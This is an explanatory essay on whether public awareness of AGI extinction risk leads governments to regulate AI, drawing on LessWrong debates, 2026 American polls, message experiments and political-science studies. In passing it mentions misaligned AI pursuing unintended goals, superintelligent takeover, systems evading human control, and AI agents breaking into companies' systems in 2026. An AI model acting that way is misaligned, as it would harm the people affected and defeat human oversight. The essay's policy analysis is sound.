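# Public pressure and the regulation of advanced AI: how it works and whether regulation is wise given AGI risk

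## The argument for informing the public, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers and campaigners fear that such a system could kill everyone or leave people with no control over their own future. Some of them think the solution is to tell the public about the danger, because the public will then make governments regulate AI. Others share the fear but think this plan is hopeless or even harmful. Many people who do not share the fear think the regulation would do damage without any benefit.

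An early, plain version of the plan appears in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of AI. The first post in the thread, *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk*, described a popular answer on a question-and-answer site. Its writer, who claimed to work in AI, held that a superhuman AI could wipe out humanity only if an insane person told it to. The post called for a campaign to bring the real problem, a machine that does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, into popular culture. A later commenter agreed, arguing that a general audience that took the problem seriously would fund far more research on it and might also convince governing bodies to regulate, "which I think would be wise". The commenter knew of two objections, that regulation would delay the benefits of AI and that public worry would make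 AI researchers secretive, but found neither convincing. The commenter was puzzled that several best-selling books on the subject had caused no general alarm or political debate.

The commenter was probably Otto Barten, who later founded the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that informs the public about threats to human survival. The only evidence for this is the resemblance between the two. In *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*, Barten (2019) introduced himself to LessWrong as a physicist, engineer, climate activist and startup founder from outside the AI field. He wrote that stopping AGI development was a new idea to AI researchers but seemed sensible to many other people. On another forum, where he signs as Otto, he says he gave up his work on the energy transition to start the Observatory.

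Barten (2022) published a fuller version under his own name that July, in *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world*. He argued that states should regulate AGI before anyone builds it, by democratic decision and with as little economic damage as possible, though he allowed that the damage might still be significant. He thought the public would accept this if it believed that the alternative was extinction. Roughly half of both elites and ordinary people would have to believe it "wholeheartedly", he thought, and a deal between the United States and China could then be enough. He saw communication as the main obstacle, because science fiction had made the idea seem ridiculous and most AI academics dismissed it. To show that progress was possible, he reported that a team of about three full-time staff had placed four pieces in major Dutch newspapers and so raised coverage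 of the topic by more than 25 per cent. If those four pieces were the whole increase, the newspapers had run fewer than sixteen before, so the percentage was high partly because there had been so little coverage.

A reader of the 2022 post called Barten's suggested rule drastic and clumsy. Barten agreed and deleted it, explaining that nobody yet knew precisely what the regulation should look like. His revised argument is therefore that the public should demand a law whose content has yet to be worked out.

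### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. People outside the field can come to understand AGI risk.
2. Those who understand it will press their governments to act.
3. That pressure changes the law.
4. The resulting law lowers the risk.
5. The reduction is worth its cost, including delay to useful AI and any side effects.

The first three claims are about politics, and a political scientist with no opinion about AI could judge them from surveys, election results and the history of earlier laws. Whether regulation is wise depends on the last two. A person can accept either group without the other. For example, someone can expect voters to force a law through and still think it will be useless or will give the lead to a less careful country. Someone else can be sure both that a halt would save lives and that no legislature will ever vote for one.

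People of both sorts have posted on LessWrong. In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety*, Barten (2020) asked states to hold AGI back until its risk had fallen below some agreed level, and most of the replies were hostile. One commenter granted that every safety researcher is in some sense for halting AGI research, but saw no remotely probable way to achieve a halt. Another expected the proposal to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Other commenters objected to the law itself rather than the politics, predicting that researchers would move to the one country outside the treaty, or that governments would end up with a repressive and ineffective system of global policing.

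Barten wanted to settle first whether postponement would be a good idea if states could carry it out. A commenter replied that nobody can answer that question without knowing how states would do it. The commenter had a point, because the effect of regulation on risk depends on what a particular law says and who enforces it, and the law's text is a product of politics. In the same thread, a veteran of the debate described how a campaigner takes a proposal to one part of a government, competes there with everyone else who has an opinion, and leaves with a compromise weaker than any side's original plan, which the other parts of the government then have to accept as well. The political premises and the premises about wisdom call for different evidence, but both concern the law that public pressure actually produces, which may look little like the one its advocates drafted.

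The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a four-in-five chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Odds like these don't refute the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had debated the matter with Barten, doubted that useful regulation was attainable. Barten agreed that it would be difficult but answered that the possible gain was large enough to make the attempt worth exploring. At worst, he told another critic, the world would postpone AGI by less than it hoped. This reply is weaker if a failed campaign could make things worse, for instance by leading to a bad law, or by alerting a government to how powerful AI may become, so that it decides to build it first.

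A more recent version of the plan doesn't need the first premise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that would turn people's existing anxiety and anger about AI into political action. Billionaire executives who seem to answer to nobody are an easy target for that anger, and people can feel it without having any view on extinction. Hedged demands, such as asking each company to promise to pause if all the others do, rally far fewer people. This is plausible political advice, but it makes the plan rely more on the fourth premise, because a public that is angry about other issues may well win a law that doesn't address extinction risk.

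### AGI, AGI risk and frontier AI

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters to anyone who wants to write the term into a statute. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding than a test of intellectual work at a skilled person's level, because the system has to act largely on its own and beat people rather than match them, and because valuable work includes nursing and plumbing. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ for a broad audience, gives the example of someone handing an AI seed capital and asking it to found a company. The FAQ says firmly that ChatGPT is not AGI.

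A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement. In the discussion under his 2019 post, Barten suggested that this self-improvement could begin before AGI exists, because AI research is analytical and fairly narrow and so might be easier to automate than most human jobs.

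AGI risk is the chance that AGI or superintelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The best-known route is misalignment, where the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Barten's 2019 list included two others, in which the system pursues the goals its makers intended but those goals are faulty, or someone removes the safeguards from a safe system. The definition excludes lost jobs, fraud and biased decisions, even when they are serious. Most people who worry about AI have at least some of these other harms in mind, and a law that deals with them well can leave AGI risk unchanged.

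Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that make them. A model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive. Lawmakers who worry about AGI mostly write rules for frontier AI, and two comments in the 2020 thread help explain why. One commenter pointed out that nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, so it is hard to see how a state could stop "AGI research" without stopping AI research in general. Another added that developers might not know when they were about to create AGI. A frontier model already exists, has an owner and took a great deal of computing power to train, and an official can check all of this. Focusing on frontier models assumes, however, that the danger will show up first in the largest and most capable ones.

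### Opinion, salience and pressure

Suppose a voter tells a pollster that companies should have to test powerful AI models before releasing them. The poll counts her opinion in full, but she chooses between candidates by their plans for rents and hospitals, and would vote for the same one if he opposed the testing rule. She has never written to her representative about AI, marched or given money to a campaign. AI therefore has almost no salience for her. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, whichever side they favour. Because AI has so little salience for her, her representative loses nothing by ignoring her opinion on it.

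Public pressure is anything citizens do that makes inaction politically damaging for officials, such as voting on the issue, protesting, writing letters or supporting campaigns. Nine in ten citizens could favour a rule, and legislators would still face no pressure if none of those citizens acted on that view. Political scientists use the word responsiveness for how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Whether responsiveness depends on high salience is an empirical question.

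Barten's target of roughly half the population is less clear than it looks, because it measures belief and the second premise is about action. His word "wholeheartedly" connects the two only if people who truly expect extinction will not base their vote on other issues, such as rents. That may be true, but a tenth of the electorate that votes on AI might worry a legislator more than a half that merely agrees when asked.

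### What governments can do

The demand to "regulate AI" covers measures with little in common. From mildest to strictest, they are roughly these:

- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish, or report to a regulator, what they know about their models, such as test results, safety plans and accidents.
- An independent audit is a check of a developer's claims and precautions by outsiders whom the developer does not control.
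- Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models do, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand.
- An emergency power to stop a model lets an official order a developer to shut it down or withdraw it when grave harm has begun or looks imminent.
- Licensing forbids anyone to build or release certain models without a government permit.
- A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable models.
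- A ban is a halt with no end date.
- A treaty commits states to common rules, ideally with some means of checking on one another.

The order is only approximate. Unlimited liability could burden a company more than a licence that every applicant receives, and a regulator who refuses all permits has in effect imposed a ban. A treaty might require nothing stricter than disclosure, but it comes last because it has to bind governments as well as companies. The largest step comes after disclosure, audit and liability, which leave the developer to decide whether to go ahead. Every later measure except a weak treaty lets the state stop the developer.

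The fourth and fifth premises have to be judged separately for each of these measures, so a person can consistently want audits and oppose a pause. Barten's own proposals have been at the strict end. After the postponement of 2020, he posted under the name otto.barten. In July 2023 he posted a *TIME* article that called a pause humanity's best bet against extinction, and in November 2024 he posted a proposal for a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". He was also open to milder ideas. When a commenter in 2020 suggested subsidies for safety research and close monitoring of AGI projects, on the model of nuclear or medical research, he called it a useful path to explore.

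### The early dispute over regulating AGI

Academic writers had disagreed years before about whether governments should regulate AGI research. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview of the early literature, reports that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AGI research in 2012, modelled on the boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. McGinnis had argued in 2010 that governments should not try to regulate AGI development and should instead fund projects to build safe AGI. He thought that rival nations might race each other, and that research that can be done in a garage is far harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that rules would give a head start to any project willing to evade them.

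A few large companies now build frontier AI in enormous data centres rather than in garages. Scherer expected something like this in 2015, when he argued that the growing role of corporations and government bodies made AI easier to regulate than McGinnis supposed. But the worry about a race between nations applies even if AI isn't built in garages, and it remains one of the main arguments against a country acting alone.

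The overview also reports a timing problem that bears on the case for informing people early. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that regulation might have to wait for a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policymakers. They noted that full human-level AGI might follow soon after such a moment, while negotiating a new arms control treaty would take considerably longer.

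## What people want from AI regulation, and how much they know

In 2026, pollsters with very different politics found that most Americans want the government to regulate AI more strictly, and that most accept that AI could endanger humanity. These findings don't establish the first two premises, that people understand AGI risk and that those who understand it press their governments to act. Someone can support regulation without understanding the risk, and even people who understand it may do nothing.

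### Six American polls

Four of the main polls of 2026 came from news organisations. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed adults a month before the midterm elections. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted a poll in September, which Boston 25 News carried. Fox News (2026) hired one Democratic and one Republican firm for a survey in May. Politico released a poll in mid-September, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.

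The other two pollsters are advocates. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and according to Common Dreams it asked about a proposal from two progressive politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The last poll is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute calls its research independent, but it favours regulation. Its poll is easier to check than the others because it published the full wording of every question, which the news stories about the other polls don't give.

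| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question, in summary | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters, among 4,506 adults | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
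| Politico, in Common Dreams | released 16 September | Americans, number not reported | Pause development of more advanced models, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | released 9 September | over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
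| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |

NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, and Fox News drew names at random from a national voter file. The AI Policy Institute used web panels that people choose to join, and they may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by age or education does not correct. Still, the reported margins of error, from 2 to 4.2 percentage points, are small compared with the differences that question wording makes.

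Support for regulation crosses party lines. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans backed stricter rules. The most common fear was about work. 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60 per cent said the same of illegal immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Only about half gave innovation that much importance.

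People can mean many things by "human control". The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. Someone who is concerned but feels that powerless may never write to a legislator.

The polls even conflict on which generation is more worried. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, however, 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. Fox News also found more urgency among older voters. The polls used different questions and samples, so a campaigner choosing an audience by age could find support for targeting either younger or older people.

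### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the most useful for studying wording because it compared the same kind of measure with different alternatives. The measure would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute calls this a ban, but it is a pause because it can end. The pause won by 63 per cent to 17 when the only alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66 to 21 to mandatory safety standards. Its support was two-thirds lower in the second comparison, although the pause was no stricter.

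The institute concludes that people were rejecting the absence of rules more than they were calling for prohibition. That fits the numbers, but the wording also made "no regulation" easy to reject. That option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the standards option was described as a way to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. If an opponent of new rules had written the options, perhaps as a choice between existing law and a new bureaucracy, "no regulation" would probably have received more than 8 per cent.

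The same thing happened with data centres. Fifty-seven per cent of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with safety rules and job protections.

The wording of a question can also affect whether people choose innovation over regulation. When Fox News asked people to choose between innovation and "protecting public interests", innovation lost by 61 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an international survey by Ipsos and Google, which is itself a frontier developer. That survey asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and regulating AI to protect the industries it might affect. Innovation won by 58 per cent to 41. The two surveys drew respondents from different countries, so we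 can't attribute the whole difference to wording, but in each question the winning option had the more appealing purpose.

Some survey questions mention no downside to regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. A voter could agree with the second statement and still oppose a law enforcing it after learning that the law might delay a medicine or let a Chinese company get ahead.

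The wording of a poll also affects support for a treaty. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 poll that gave American voters arguments for both international and national regulation. They preferred international regulation by 41 per cent to 24. In the Fox News poll, voters chose between coordinating with other countries and having the United States act independently, and they split 51 to 49. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans did not.

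The preference for some oversight holds despite all this. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, always at least two and a half times the opposition. Even if the wording helped the institute's side by ten points, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents. A legislator can therefore be fairly sure that voters prefer some rules to none, but much less sure how strict voters want those rules to be.

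### Two polls on a pause

This leaves a lot of room for argument, as the two September polls on a pause show. Data for Progress found 68 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. A week later, Politico published a poll with 48 per cent in favour and 31 per cent against. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar proposal can cite the first poll to say that two-thirds of voters want it, and opponents can cite the second to say that fewer than half of Americans want a pause.

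Part of the gap comes from people who took no side. They made up 7 per cent of the Data for Progress sample and 21 per cent of Politico's. Among people who took a side, support was 73 per cent in the first poll (68 out of 93) and 61 per cent in the second (48 out of 79), so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12.

The questions probably account for much of the rest. Politico's respondents chose between a pause and continued development, so anyone who liked AI had an option to pick. Data for Progress asked whether people supported a proposal that would end the pause once a new federal regulator had set rules, which makes it sound less drastic. The proposal also combined the pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a voter who liked only the ban still had to give one answer to both. In addition, Data for Progress surveyed likely voters, while Politico reported on Americans in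 general.

Both figures are right, but only about a fifth of voters chose a halt in the AI Policy Institute's survey, which offered binding standards as an alternative. That is closer to the choice Congress would face, because if it could pass a pause, it could also pass something milder. Many people would therefore accept Barten's strict proposals, but far fewer would choose them first.

### Wanting rules from a government few trust

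Americans also doubt the government that would write the rules. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average across countries was 54 per cent, and Singapore's share was 81 per cent. Here too, the answers depend on the wording. When the Pew Research Center asked about regulating AI "effectively", 44 per cent of Americans expressed trust and 47 per cent expressed distrust.

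Dreksler and colleagues found the same combination in older surveys. In 2023, 82 per cent of US voters said technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry, and 63 per cent of the public thought government regulators understood new technologies too poorly to regulate them well.

Distrust makes the second premise harder to satisfy. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. People in either group have no obvious way to vote for regulation, even if they strongly want it. But a party that won their trust on AI might gain their votes.

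None of these answers measures salience. A voter can call regulation "extremely urgent" when a pollster has just asked about AI, as 40 per cent did in a Fox News poll, and then forget about it. A better test is to ask people to rank AI against other problems. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, did this in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That was before most of the events that made AI a campaign issue in 2026. That year, 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become more important politically, but this does not show whether it would decide their own votes. Exit polls, which question people as they leave the polling station, come closer to measuring that.

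### What people know

Americans have become much more familiar with AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. According to Pew figures in the AI Index, the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025.

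People have become familiar with AI without learning much about how it works. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether large language models such as ChatGPT use prediction techniques, follow a predefined set of rules, or have a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Only 24 per cent of the group whose answers the paper reports chose prediction, the correct answer. Random guessing would have produced about 33 per cent, which means many people held a definite but mistaken idea, even though a correct answer earned a small cash reward.

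This is an imperfect test of the first premise. A person can grasp why a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous without knowing how anyone trains it, just as most people understand the danger of nuclear war without knowing physics. But the mistake matters for some rules. Someone who thinks engineers write a chatbot's behaviour line by line will expect them to be able to correct it the same way, and may see little reason to stop a company from building a larger one.

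Many people also have no settled view of regulation. A 2025 survey in all fifty states asked whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough. About a third of respondents were not sure, while 41 per cent said not far enough and 27 per cent said too far.

### Is concern about extinction rising or falling?

Three sets of figures seem to conflict. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a steep rise in awareness that AI could cause human extinction. The Observatory, Barten's organisation, asks Americans to list, in order of probability, three events that could "potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if they name AI or something similar, including robots and computers. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent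 in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026.

The Seismic Foundation reportedly found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent over two years. But Reuters/Ipsos found that about 62 per cent of voters said in both August 2025 and October 2026 that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk.

The Observatory and Reuters/Ipsos figures are compatible. The Observatory measures which dangers come to mind without a prompt, while Ipsos named the danger and asked whether people believed in it. Someone who would have agreed with Ipsos in 2025 may only recently have started to think of AI when asked about extinction. Others may believe in the danger but consider nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more likely, so they leave AI off their list of three. News about AI can bring the danger to mind more easily without convincing anyone new.

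"Aware" is therefore a loose label for what the Observatory measures. It excludes someone who knows the argument well but rejects it, and includes someone who wrote "robots" after seeing a film. The Observatory calls the method rough and says that some participants did not take every question seriously. Each survey had 300 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The latest rise was from about 72 people to about 102, or ten percentage points. In random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the rise is probably real among Prolific users, though it is less certain how well they represent the country.

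The Seismic figure is harder to explain because it covers roughly 2023 to 2025, when the Observatory's measure was rising. People could have thought of AI more readily and worried about it less, for instance because they had started using chatbots and nothing terrible had happened. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, and it cites Seismic's own 2025 survey as one of them. Two of its authors work for Seismic. The foundation's five-country fieldwork took place in June 2025, so the earlier 67 per cent probably comes from another survey with a different question. Until someone asks a comparable sample the same question, the halving is weak evidence of any change in opinion. Dreksler and colleagues complained in 2025 that the United States had no comprehensive,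 long-running tracker of attitudes to AI.

None of these numbers shows majority support for a law aimed at preventing extinction. When the Observatory's measure was at 24 per cent, Otto wrote that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction, rather than harms such as job loss, was still unlikely.

### What happens when people get information

Surveys cannot show whether a campaign would change anyone's mind. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation,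 or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but this did not recur in the third. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

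This gives the first premise modest support. A few headlines can shift belief, and people can worry about both kinds of harm without choosing between them. But believing that AI could cause a catastrophe takes much less knowledge than understanding how it could, and the participants answered immediately after reading, so the shift may not last.

The Observatory's earlier studies found that people who were aware of the extinction risk, and some who were not, often supported far-reaching regulation such as a government-imposed pause. This doesn't prove that awareness caused the support, because people who already distrust AI are more likely both to name it as a danger and to want it stopped.

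In a late 2024 study of 11,418 people, Battiston and colleagues showed randomly chosen participants a made-up politician's statement about AI and automation. One version promised new jobs, another warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions, and a third gave both sides. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no difference between the groups. They might have missed a small effect in the smaller sample, and the US election took place in between, but campaigners who rely on a single message should expect most of its effect to fade.

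The researchers also offered participants a choice of petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent of all participants did. The researchers calculate that this rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States if everyone in the country were shown the petition. The procedure discouraged signing, because participants had to wait until the end of a long survey and then follow a link to another site. Even so, the gap suggests that many people who express support in a poll won't act on it.

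All these experiments gave people a short text and no chance to question it. A deliberative poll would test the first premise better. Its organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings and time to question experts and one another, and then survey them again. These citizens might understand the argument about misaligned goals and still reject it, which experiments that only show people headlines can't detect.

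### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

If people need to act as well as believe, campaigners have to choose what to tell them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction are the wrong choice, for three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find accelerating AI self-improvement unrealistic, and they respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives, as a takeover by superintelligent machines is for most of them. The paper also reports that open letters and summits about the danger barely affected internet searches for "AI extinction", whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

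To test the claim, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Extinction came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

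This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. It also recorded what people found compelling but didn't test whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower a theme's score considerably. Mental health scored low because of a single line about an AI therapist.

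There is stronger evidence that extinction motivates people less than other concerns about AI. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, human extinction scored 14 and environmental harm scored 100. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation. Two studies in two countries have now ranked extinction last.

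The other half of the claim, that concrete harms do mobilise people, has less support. Jobs scored 58 in the British trial, well behind the environment, though the American study had put them first. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the warning about jobs made people want more government intervention but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest why. People cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely saw losing it to AI as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

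Defenders of extinction warnings can also reply that campaigners have mostly described extinction in abstract terms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a test of several stories about AI harms. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only invented story about the future; the others came from news reports. If a story about a future victim can be more compelling than stories about present harms, extinction warnings may be unpersuasive partly because of how people tell them. The 1983 film *The Day After* made the prospect of nuclear war vivid in a similar way. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover.

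That answer may become weaker as AI systems do more harm. Both message tests were run before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. If people respond to dangers they can picture, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, loss of control should be easier to communicate once there are examples of it. The rise from 24 to 34 per cent in the Observatory's survey is consistent with this, and its author suspects that the incidents contributed. The Reuters/Ipsos figure stayed at 62 per cent, which suggests that not many people were newly convinced, though neither survey measured willingness to act.

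Finally, a movement needs a few people who will work on a cause for years as well as many who will sign something once. Extinction may be a good message for the first group even if it is a poor one for the second, but the message tests cannot settle this because they scored the average response. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger brought the existing AI safety community into the field, though they think its members are unusual in this. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists as a possible failure that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilize anyone in real life.

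## When public opinion changes what legislators do

The third premise is that public pressure changes the law. Political scientists have tested this on hundreds of issues other than AI. Their results look contradictory, mainly because the studies measured different things. Some researchers asked whether policy changes when public opinion changes. Others asked whether existing policy matches what most people want, or which citizens get their way when they disagree.

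### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) used repeated poll questions to identify 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Within a year of the shift, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, in the opposite direction in 75 and not at all in 120, with nine unclear. When policy moved, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, and the match was best for large, lasting shifts on salient issues. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so the sample probably makes government look more responsive than it is.

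*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with what the state did. States were much more likely to have a policy when more residents supported it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both findings can hold if, for example, states tend to adopt a policy only when about 65 per cent of residents want it. Policy would then depend heavily on opinion, but majorities between 50 and 65 per cent would usually not get the policy they want.

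Matsusaka (2010) got a similar result for ten prominent issues across the fifty states. Policy matched the majority's view in 59 per cent of the 500 combinations of state and issue, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Lax and Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion more closely on salient issues. But *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of immigration and health care using newer data, found that majorities still often didn't get the policy they wanted.

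The best-known result is also the most pessimistic. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to federal policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. In a statistical model that included all three, affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Bashir (2015) quotes this conclusion but disputes it on statistical grounds.

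The word "independent" matters because the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) reanalysed the same data and found the two groups on opposite sides of only 185 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent, a difference of about eleven proposals over two decades. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argued that even where the groups differ in how strongly they support a policy, the outcome is about the same as if the government served only the middle class.

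Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own, and will lose when the rich want something else. He calculated that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this figure came from 5.1 per cent of the data. Giving middle-income people the same success rate in those cases would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

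The argument continues. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that analysing only the issues on which income groups differ misled researchers by producing Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about this in a post on Gelman's blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026). Gelman suggested that people had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative claim, and he thought it still looked true.

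For AI, the dispute about income matters less than the finding about business groups, because frontier developers are businesses in a very different position from an affluent family. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers can earn together. The replies by Enns and by Branham and colleagues mostly don't address the finding about business groups.

Gilens and Page also reported that when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it about 43 per cent of the time. Mandatory safety standards for AI had about 80 per cent support in the AI Policy Institute's poll so, as a starting estimate, they have somewhat less than an even chance of becoming law within four years. The chance could be quite different for AI, depending on how voters' opinion reaches the people who write the law. It can reach them in four main ways.

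### Fear of losing votes

A legislator may support a popular law because she expects to lose votes by opposing it. She will lose them only if voters find out what she did, enough of them care about it more than about everything else they like in her, and a rival offers something different.

Suppose a legislator won by 4,000 votes in a district where 100,000 people voted. Each supporter who switches to her rival narrows her lead by two votes, so 2,000 switchers, or 2 per cent of voters, would wipe it out. If she had won by 30,000, it would take 15,000. She also has to weigh the votes she would lose by opposing the law against those she would lose by supporting it, including any her rival could win with an angry donor's money. The share of her constituents who favour the law in a poll is not part of this calculation.

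The best recent evidence suggests that legislators rarely vote out of this fear. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared legislators' votes on 33 state laws with their districts' votes in referendums that citizens had forced on the same laws. Across 4,192 votes, legislators sided with the district majority 66 per cent of the time. They did so 93 per cent of the time when the majority's view fitted their ideology and 28 per cent of the time when it didn't.

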